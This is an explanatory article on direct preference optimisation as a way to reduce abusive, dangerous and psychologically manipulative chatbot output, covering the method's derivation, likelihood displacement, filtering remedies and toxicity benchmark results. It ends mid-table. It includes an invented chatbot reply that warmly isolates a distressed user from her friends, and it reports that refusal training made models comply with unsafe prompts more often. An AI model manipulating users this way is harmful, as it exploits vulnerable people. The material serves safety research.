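# Direct preference optimisation as a way to reduce harmful, aggressive or psychologically inappropriate chatbot output

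## Harmful output in chatbots and how preference tuning works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of replies to the same prompt. Developers mark one reply in each pair as better, then adjust the model so that it becomes more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for the reinforcement learning then used to train chatbots on human preferences. DPO works with any notion of "better". *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of the datasets used in this kind of training, lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style among the usual aims. Harmlessness is the relevant aim for chatbots that insult their users, explain how to do something dangerous, or make a person in distress feel worse.

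### From web text to chatbot

A chatbot of this kind starts as a base model. In pre-training, a neural network processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues text rather than answering the person who typed it. Given a question about a lost password, it may well produce four more questions about passwords, because web pages often list questions that way.

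Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write example replies to prompts, and the model learns to imitate those replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Preference tuning, the third stage, uses comparisons between replies. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, so each ranking can provide many training examples. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The later stages have a larger effect than the small amount of data they use would suggest. The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable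 numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

*WildTrace* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual methods in current training, and the developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, applied them in that order. In the last stage, they rewarded answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Tone and manners probably depend more on the two earlier stages.

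### Where hostile text comes from

A model that learns to predict web text also learns to produce the hostile text in it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classified three million web pages from three collections that developers use for pre-training. They counted 4.1% of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, both already filtered. These figures are estimates, because OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the pages using a prompt that caught 79% of the toxic pages in a test set labelled by two experts. The figures also cover much more than abuse, since sexual content makes up over half of the Common Crawl figure, while hate and violence account for 0.2% of pages. In FineWeb the largest toxic category is self-inflicted harm, at 1.6%, which includes pages that romanticise suicide or promote extreme dieting.

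These shares are small, but they show up in the output. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, found that 4.3% of the training documents for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were toxic. They then gave the model the first halves of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. At least one of the 25 was toxic for 88% of toxic openings and 48% of harmless ones. Mendu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with a single continuation per opening, and got toxic text after 76% of toxic openings and just under 10% of safe ones. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the scoring and the number of attempts differ, but in both, toxic text was much more common after toxic openings. An angry user supplies a hostile opening, and a base model that replies with hostility is continuing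 the text as pre-training taught it to.

Cleaning the training text only partly reduces harmful output. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes that toxic material survives the usual filters, which look for bad words and suspect web addresses. Banning swear words and slurs from GPT-2's output also helped little: in Gehman and colleagues' test, it reduced the 48% to 43%, whereas further pre-training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. Crude filters can also remove text that a chatbot should learn from, such as a medical article on suicide prevention that contains the phrase "self-harm". Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should be aware of a misconception held by half the population, without asserting it half the time. Similarly, a chatbot that talks to people in abusive relationships needs to know how abusers talk. Preference tuning aims to keep such knowledge and change which replies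 the model tends to give.

### Three kinds of harmful output

People use "toxic", "unsafe" and "harmful" to mean at least three different things, and a model can improve on one while staying the same or getting worse on another.

The most familiar kind of harmful output is abusive or aggressive wording, such as insults, threats, slurs and open contempt. Software can look for it because the offence is in the words themselves. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Gehman and colleagues used, estimates how likely a text is to count as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment". Such programs rely heavily on vocabulary and tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English.

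Replies that help with dangerous requests, such as how to commit fraud, are harmful because of their content, even when their tone is courteous. Mendu and colleagues reproduce a reply in which Qwen2, a safety-trained chatbot, supplies methods of self-harm. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, but this can also make them refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The remaining kind is psychological toxicity. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's capacity to "exhibit or encourage harmful psychological behaviors" through its interactions, without using toxic language in individual sentences. Their main examples are narcissism and manipulation. They distinguish it from explicit toxicity, such as slurs, and implicit toxicity, such as insults made through euphemism or metaphor, because detectors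 for both work sentence by sentence, while psychological toxicity shows in the exchange as a whole.

In an invented example, a user writes that her partner has left, that two friends have not returned her calls and that she has hardly slept. The chatbot replies: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Sadly, it's at moments like these that people show us how little we mean to them. You don't have to keep reaching out and getting hurt. I'm here day or night, and I don't think anyone else understands you the way I do." A toxicity classifier would probably pass this reply, because every sentence is polite and most are warm. Yet the reply confirms her worst reading of the unreturned calls and steers her away from her friends and towards the chatbot.

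The definition has soft edges. Li and colleagues give examples of harmful behaviour but no list, and "capacity" could cover a model that manipulates a user once in a million conversations. Psychological safety, the companion term, means a chatbot's freedom from psychological toxicity, so its content depends on how a given study measures it. Li and colleagues measured it with personality and well-being questionnaires written for people, and on these, models with training against toxic wording did not reliably do better. (Management researchers use the same phrase for something unrelated, the freedom to speak up in a team.)

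Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how somebody would later use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions about whether the reply denigrates a protected class, contains violent content, gives harmful advice, or encourages or fails to discourage self-harm. These questions cover a good deal of abusive wording and dangerous help, but none of them deals with manipulation.

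### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two replies, the chosen and the rejected. An invented pair for a user who is both angry and frightened could look like this:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | You people said the refund would take three days. It's been two weeks, my rent is due on Friday and I can't pay it. You're useless and I'm sick of being treated like an idiot. |
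| Chosen reply | Two weeks is a long way past three days, and with rent due on Friday I can see why you're angry. I can't look into your account, so I don't know where the money is. The payments team can tell you the date they sent it and the reference number. Shall I help you write to them now? It may also be worth warning your landlord today, and I can help with that message too. |
| Rejected reply | There is no need to take that tone. The policy clearly states that three days is an estimate, as you would know if you had read it. In future, you may want to plan your finances so that you don't depend on a refund. |

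The rejected reply is hostile, even though it contains no swearing and might get a low toxicity score. The model learns from the contrast between the two replies. If the rejected reply were a string of obscenities, the contrast would lie mostly in vocabulary, and the model might learn to stop swearing but continue to lecture. Training against manipulation would require a pair in which the rejected reply is manipulative, perhaps one like the warm reply above.

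A model can also learn from unintended differences between the replies. In the table, the chosen reply is both more patient and longer than the rejected one, and nothing in the pair indicates that it was chosen for its patience rather than its length. Over thousands of pairs, a model can learn either trait. The *Olmo 3* developers used this effect deliberately, adjusting the length of replies in their preference data to encourage concise answers.

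### Who writes and labels the pairs

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, the model writes two replies and a person picks the better one. That person is often a crowd worker or contractor. OpenAI's contractors had passed a screening test, partly for their ability to spot harmful output, but they still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with harmlessness, and in the final evaluation it told them to do the reverse. The resulting models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. This gain is modest, but nobody has shown that the instruction to put helpfulness first kept it small.

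Other developers gave less guidance. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise a team that let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They also object that such workers judge isolated examples, outside the setting where a reply does harm. This second objection applies especially to psychological toxicity, because a labeller who sees only one reply cannot know what the user did next.

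Language models can also do the labelling, at about a tenth of the cost by one estimate that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite. The written instruction given to the model then becomes the standard for choosing between replies. One such instruction asked for the less harmful reply, the one more likely to come from a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person". The critics object that this equates good manners with harmlessness. The invented reply to the sleepless user, for example, would score fairly well on "polite" and "friendly". Models can write the replies as well. Li and colleagues built 4,318 pairs in which the chosen texts were questionnaire answers that scored as agreeable and emotionally stable. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote an opposing answer to each, which served as the rejected text.

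Clinicians would be better able to notice a warm reply that discourages somebody from seeking company, but their time is expensive. Users can label replies for free by pressing a thumbs-up button. These labels usefully record how a reply felt to the person who received it, but a lonely user might well give the manipulative reply a thumbs-up.

DPO's only information about which reply is better comes from the label, whoever provides it. Standard DPO also assumes that all labellers share the same preferences. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this assumption often pulls the model towards the majority's preferences and neglects minority views. If most labellers find a brisk reply acceptable and a few find it cruel, the model learns that the reply is acceptable.

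### How DPO differs from the alternatives

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, distinguishes the main methods by the data they need. Supervised fine-tuning uses only good replies, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO both start from comparisons between replies. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which reply people would prefer. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. DPO pursues the same mathematical objective without a reward model or new replies. It trains the chatbot directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and measures every change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference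 model. A setting called beta controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to that copy.

The drawback of this saving is that the stored pairs stay the same while the model changes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, therefore uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of DPO, so that the feedback applies to replies the model currently writes. The difference could matter for hostile output. If all the rejected replies contain crude insults but the model's actual fault is sarcasm, no pair addresses that fault. To reduce the mismatch at the outset, Rafailov and colleagues advise starting from the model that wrote the replies in the pairs or, where that is impossible, fine-tuning on the chosen replies first.

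Researchers with little computing power can tune a model with even fewer resources. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a fine-tuning method that freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, this reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. Li and colleagues combined LoRA with DPO to tune Llama-2-chat-7B, an open chatbot from Meta with seven billion parameters.

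### How researchers measure the result

A toxicity classifier scores the wording of a reply and is fast enough to cover hundreds of thousands of texts. A model judge, which is a language model that grades replies against written instructions, can consider content, such as whether a reply gave real help with a dangerous request. Personality questionnaires present the chatbot with statements to agree or disagree with, on the assumption that its answers relate in some way to how it would treat a user. Human raters, whether clinicians or lay readers, can judge how a reply would affect a person in distress, but they are slow and often disagree with each other, as OpenAI's contractors did.

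## Theory: what the training formula rewards

DPO adjusts a chatbot's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit the labels on the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss formula from the RLHF objective. Their derivation explains how a chatbot can fit every label in a dataset while its gentle replies become less likely.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

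The aim of RLHF is a chatbot whose replies earn a high reward while its probabilities stay close to those of the reference model. For a prompt x and a reply y, this means maximising

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the chatbot in training, π_ref is the reference model, and r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good the reply is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the replies that the chatbot writes, using natural logarithms. It is zero when both models give the same probability to every reply, and it grows when the chatbot often writes replies that were unlikely in the reference model. The setting β (beta) controls how heavily the formula penalises this divergence.

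For any given reward, the model that maximises this expression is

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. This model is optimal because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_best). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_best. For example, if two replies are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.2 higher, the best model makes that reply about 7.4 times as likely as the other when β = 0.1, but only about 1.5 times as likely when β = 0.5.

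Z(x) is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write, so computing it is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_best(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

They then inserted this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. According to that model, the probability that people prefer one reply to another is σ(difference between the two rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Both replies in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which disappears in the subtraction. Putting the chatbot in training in the place of the best model gives the DPO loss for one pair:

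loss = −log σ(β [log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

In this formula, π(chosen) is the probability that the chatbot gives to the chosen reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The first log-ratio is positive if training has made the chosen reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The second log-ratio measures the same change for the rejected reply, and the square bracket subtracts it from the first. Multiplying the result by β and applying σ gives the model's estimate of the probability that the chosen reply would be labelled the better one. Taking −log makes the loss small when this estimate is high. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

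The cancellation that reduces the compute DPO needs also removes information. Adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best model, so a preference label cannot distinguish a pair of good replies from a pair of bad ones. If one reply is cruel and the other slightly less cruel, the loss favours the less cruel reply just as it would favour the kinder of two kind replies.

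Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, using a program that detects positive sentiment as the true reward. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue reviews positively, with values of β from 0.05 to 5. At every distance from the reference model, DPO achieved higher reward than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO was trained directly on the program's scores. DPO therefore optimised the RLHF objective well in a case where a single number captured the goal.

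### What the gradient does to each reply

The gradient of the loss determines how each training step changes the parameters. For one pair, the step pushes in the direction

β × σ(β [log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) − log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)]) × (direction that raises log π(chosen) − direction that raises log π(rejected))

So each training step makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely. The σ term is a weight that starts at 0.5, rises if the model favours the rejected reply and shrinks towards zero as the gap in favour of the chosen reply grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence. Without this weight, training against rejected replies can ruin the model's output. Rafailov and colleagues tried an older method that lacks it, and the resulting model summarised forum posts with long strings of the word "when".

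The push towards the chosen reply and the push against the rejected one act on the same parameters. If the network represents the two replies similarly, the push against the rejected reply also lowers the probability of the chosen one, sometimes enough to make it less likely overall. The formula also scores each reply as a whole without specifying which words should change, and in safety training much of the change tends to occur in the opening words.

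### A worked example

Suppose that a gentle reply is the chosen one, a hostile reply is the rejected one, and β is 0.1.

| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the gentle reply | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability of the hostile reply | −38 | −58 |
| Gap between the two changes | 0 | −2 − (−20) = 18 |
| β × gap | 0 | 1.8 |
| σ(β × gap) | 0.5 | 0.858 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.153 |

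Before training, the hostile reply was about seven times as likely as the gentle one. After training, the gentle reply is millions of times as likely as the hostile one, and the loss has fallen by more than three quarters. But the log-probability of the gentle reply has dropped by 2, so the model is only about 14% (e^−2) as likely to produce it as before.

The loss would be the same if the gentle reply had risen from −40 to −22 and the hostile reply had stayed at −38, since the gap between the two changes would again be 18. The formula rewards only this gap and has no term for how likely the gentle reply is in its own right.

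The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so any probability these two replies lose must go to others. Neither was ever likely to appear word for word, since even a log-probability of −38 means fewer than one reply in 10^16. But the parameters that produce this gentle reply also produce thousands of similar ones, which may become rarer along with it. Other gentle replies could replace them, but so could evasive replies or a kind of hostility that nobody included in the pairs.

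### How firmly β holds the model

*SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that β scales the gap inside the loss and so controls how strongly training pushes the model away from the reference model. The example reaches a loss of 0.153 at a gap of 18 when β = 0.1, but at a gap of only 3.6 when β = 0.5. In both cases, the weight in the gradient has shrunk by the same proportion by that point. A higher β therefore tends to keep the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

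The penalty restrains the model less than the derivation suggests. In the RLHF objective, it can restrain the model because the rewards are finite. But a typical preference dataset has only one label for each pair. Taken at face value, that label means that people prefer the chosen reply 100% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward, which no finite β can outweigh.

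In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) study a simplified case in which no reply appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each reply. They prove that the loss then reaches its minimum as the probability of every rejected reply goes to zero, provided that each chosen reply keeps some probability, however small. Almost all the probability can end up on replies that never appeared in the data. In this setting, β affects how fast the model approaches that state but not the state itself. Fisch and colleagues consider the simplification fairly realistic, because real models have billions of parameters and their training data has few labels per pair. The proof shows the direction in which the model drifts, but developers can stop training well before it reaches the extreme.

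One response is to set a target for the gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes identity policy optimisation, a relative of DPO with a squared loss that penalises gaps above the target as well as below it. This keeps the relative probabilities of the two replies near those in the reference model.

### Situations and qualities that the pairs leave out

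*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses single training steps and shows that a reply gets no preference signal of its own if it never appears in a pair. In a real network, training still changes the probability of such replies because the network uses the same parameters for all replies, but the labels do not control how it changes. If a dataset contains conversations with angry customers but none with frightened teenagers, the chatbot's manner towards the teenagers depends on how the network generalises from the conversations it was trained on.

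Some of what a model learns through DPO carries over to new kinds of text. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the DPO model's summaries better than the reference summaries in 36% of cases, compared with 26% for PPO. The comparison with PPO is encouraging, but moving from forum posts to news is probably a smaller step than moving from rudeness to a mental health crisis.

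Uneven coverage in the preference data can make a model worse even when every label is correct. The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and reply. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three replies whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The model in the example has a single parameter, and any change that makes the middling reply more likely makes the best one less likely. If most comparisons are between the middling reply and the worst, DPO makes the middling reply more likely, and the average reward falls because the best reply becomes less likely. A dataset meant to reduce hostility could have the same imbalance if thousands of its pairs compare a bland reply with an insult and very few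 compare a warm reply with a bland one.

The case is deliberately tiny and the proof assumes a high β, so it establishes that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are in chatbots. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to make up for what the model cannot represent. It was better than DPO at matching human preferences that were not used in training.

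The label also reduces all the qualities of a reply to one choice. Suppose a user asks how many sleeping tablets he can take after drinking. One reply is warm and names a dangerous number, and the other curtly tells him to take none. A sensible labeller picks the curt reply, and DPO then trains the model away from both the dangerous number and the warmth. Only further pairs, in which the labeller prefers a warm, safe reply to a curt, safe one, can separate the two. This mixing of kindness, safety and usefulness is one reason for the safety-specific variants of DPO.

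The original evaluation of DPO has the same ambiguity. Rafailov and colleagues trained a chatbot on about 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, with labels covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, but they asked GPT-4 only which reply was more helpful. The chatbot did well, but the test did not measure whether it had become less harmful.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for what happens to the gentle reply in the worked example. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen replies while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the replies that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

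They tested a minimal case by training three models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it. When "Yes" was the chosen answer and "No" the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" in Meta's Llama-3-8B dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless, because the probability moved to variants such as a lower-case "yes". When "No" was chosen over "Never", which means roughly the same, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most.

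The proposed explanation concerns how a language model represents words. The model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and a DPO step moves the model's internal state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" share a large component that represents their common meaning. Subtracting one from the other removes most of that component, and the remainder may point towards unrelated or even opposite words.

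The same thing happened with full replies to dangerous requests. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chatbots that already had some safety training, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. Each chatbot wrote two replies to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A model judge labelled each reply as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the chosen reply. If both were of the same type, a reward model selected the chosen reply. Because the chatbots already refused most of the time, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

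After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts that Razin and colleagues kept out of training. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this result, because the training aimed only at refusal. Training against one refusal weakened refusals in general, so the models complied more often.

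Both chatbots are small by current standards, and Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. The danger seems greatest when developers refine a chatbot that already behaves fairly well, because its two replies to a prompt will often be similar.

Training pairs meant to reduce subtle hostility may well run into this problem. To isolate lecturing or manipulation, the rejected reply has to resemble the chosen one in most other respects, and such close pairs could increase displacement. Razin and colleagues tested refusals, not tone, so we don't know how serious the problem is for hostile or manipulative replies.

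### Proposed remedies

Razin and colleagues' remedy is to remove the pairs whose replies are too similar. They measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As a model reads through a reply, it computes a hidden embedding at each token, which is a vector that represents the text so far. If H stands for the sum of these vectors over a reply, then

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

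where the dot multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A higher score means that the model represents the two replies more similarly. In tests on ordinary preference data, groups of pairs with higher scores showed larger falls in the probability of the chosen replies, and in groups with low scores the chosen replies became more likely. Counting how many edits would turn one reply into the other did not predict displacement. Two replies with similar wording may therefore be safe to use, provided the model represents them differently.

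For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept, so the remedy required discarding at least 85% of the data. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen reply, also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Pairs drawn from many models and labelled by people caused no displacement. Varied pairs may be the simplest protection for a developer who can afford them.

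Other researchers have changed the loss. Fisch and colleagues first train a separate reward model, then train the chatbot so that its own gap between two replies matches the difference in reward, which gives the gap a finite target. Their method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data, but it brings back the reward model that DPO had removed. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for a replacement for the KL divergence in the original objective that would keep the probabilities of both replies from falling towards zero.

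Stopping training early might also avoid part of the fall in the chosen reply's probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked both replies during DPO and found that the chosen reply slowly became more likely before declining, while the rejected reply declined throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in models that handle images as well as text. Its remedy puts most of the pressure on the rejected reply, so that the chosen one stays fairly steady. To stop at the peak instead, a developer would have to monitor the probability of the chosen replies, since the loss keeps falling after that point.

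*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether pairs of similar replies should be discarded. It argues that they may still contain useful information even if they don't suit a loss based on the gap, and it favours small changes to the model that make the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely at the same time.

### Poor pairs and filtered DPO

Even with distinct replies and a well-behaved loss, DPO can only steer the chatbot towards the replies in its training data. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when some of these replies are poor. A chosen reply only has to be better than the rejected one, so it may be worse than what the chatbot would have written without this training. DPO still raises its probability, and since probabilities add up to one, better replies become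 less likely.

One experiment compared DPO with RLHF on a very small model, using one dataset of good pairs and another in which half the pairs were of lower quality. DPO did worse on the mixed data, while RLHF did about equally well on both datasets. This fits DPO's dependence on stored replies.

Filtered DPO uses a reward model only to filter the training data. Developers train the reward model on the same preference pairs. Before each pass through the data, the chatbot writes a new reply to every prompt, and the reward model scores both that reply and the chosen one. If the new reply scores higher, developers permanently remove the pair from the dataset. The chatbot then trains on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO. The filter becomes stricter as the chatbot's own replies improve, so a pair kept in the first pass may be removed by the fifth.

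Morimura and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue sets with a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot. To imitate a project with few good examples, they kept the original replies for a quarter of the data and generated the rest with the starting model. On the harmless set, GPT-4o rated the DPO chatbot's reply above the starting model's in 89.1% of comparisons, and the filtered DPO chatbot's in 94.4%. On the helpful set, the figures were 54.3% and 62.8%. The gains were consistent over three runs, though all the models were small and the main scores came from automatic judges.

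The method checks only the chosen replies. Morimura and colleagues reason that a good reply in the rejected position does little harm, because the model can still give plenty of other good replies. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment counts against this, since most of its rejected replies were good refusals and suppressing them led the model to comply. A careful developer would probably need to check for both poor chosen replies and pairs that are too alike.

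Filtering also depends on the labellers' judgement, because the reward model learns from their choices. If they liked a manipulative reply, the reward model would probably score it highly, and the filter would keep it.

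## Experiments scored by toxicity classifiers

The DPO loss can fall without a chatbot's replies becoming any kinder, so researchers have to test the replies directly. They usually test for abusive wording automatically, by giving the model the opening of a text that is likely to provoke abuse, letting it write a continuation, and scoring the continuation with a toxicity classifier. Lower scores after DPO mean that the model is producing less of the language the classifier detects.

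### How a test runs

Many tests take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. To build this dataset, Gehman and colleagues collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 1. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, which made offensive sentences far more common than they are on the web. They used the first half of each sentence, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. For a harder test, researchers use the "challenge" subset, 1,199 prompts that provoke extremely toxic text.

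RTP-LX is a multilingual successor to RealToxicityPrompts with about 1,000 prompts. Some are professional translations of the original prompts, and others are handwritten to provoke abuse specific to one culture.

The model typically adds about 20 tokens to each prompt. It chooses tokens partly at random, so it can write something different each time, and many studies take 25 continuations per prompt. The studies below use these metrics:

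| Metric | Definition | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | Mean classifier score over all continuations | Lower |
| Expected maximum toxicity | Highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts | Lower |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more | Lower |
| Perplexity | Exponential of the average negative log-probability per token | Lower |
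| F1 | Word overlap between the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the real one, combining precision and recall | Higher |
| Distinct n-grams | Share of the n-word sequences in the continuations that are different from one another | Higher |

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so it can be high even when toxic continuations are rare. If each continuation had an independent 2.5% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be about 47%.

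The last three metrics are included because a model that writes gibberish also gets a low toxicity score. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Some researchers measure the tuned model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which shows whether it can still predict ordinary English. Others use a separate model to measure the perplexity of the tuned model's continuations, which shows whether they read fluently. Perplexities from the two methods are not comparable.

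### GPT-2 and three newer models

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, ran this test on GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They generated 24,576 preference pairs automatically, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was its output when a small toxicity detector steered it towards abuse. The model stopped improving after training on about 6,000 pairs.

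After DPO, GPT-2's average Perspective toxicity score on the 1,199 challenge prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.34, and F1 barely changed, from 0.193 to 0.195. Subtracting a single toxicity-related vector from GPT-2's internal state, with no further training, lowered the toxicity score nearly as much, to 0.245, at a similar perplexity.

The continuations show the change more clearly. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model supplied an obscenity, while the tuned model wrote "work" and went on to praise the person's work. Given "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original model swore again, and the tuned model wrote "it". "Full of it" is hardly kinder, but it leaves out the swear word, which a classifier would detect most easily.

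In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same pairs and prompts on GPT-2 and three newer base models. They used a different classifier, the open program Detoxify. They also reported the logarithm of perplexity, which the table converts into a percentage rise.

| Model | Classifier | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Rise in perplexity |
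|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (Lee and colleagues) | Perspective | 0.453 | 0.208 | 8% |
| GPT-2 medium (Yang and colleagues) | Detoxify | 0.545 | 0.210 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Detoxify | 0.496 | 0.241 | 112% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Detoxify | 0.488 | 0.245 | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | Detoxify | 0.507 | 0.191 | 28% |

The average toxicity score fell by half or more in every model, so the effect is not limited to GPT-2. The rise in perplexity varied much more between models. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text more than doubled, although its F1 fell only from 0.225 to 0.221. Different training settings might have kept Llama's perplexity lower, but the small rise in GPT-2's perplexity is clearly a poor predictor of how the same preference pairs affect a larger model.

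These models learned from pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and none of them was a chatbot, so the results don't show how a chatbot would answer a user who insults it.

### English pairs tested in 17 languages

Developers have far more preference data in English than in most other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested whether training on English pairs alone would reduce toxic output in other languages. They trained six multilingual base models on Lee and colleagues' pairs, then prompted them with RTP-LX in 17 languages and used Perspective to score 25 continuations per prompt. They measured fluency by the perplexity of the continuations under a separate model.

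| Model | Parameters trained | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.74 → 23.68 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.56 → 25.38 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Under 2% | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.07 → 21.59 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
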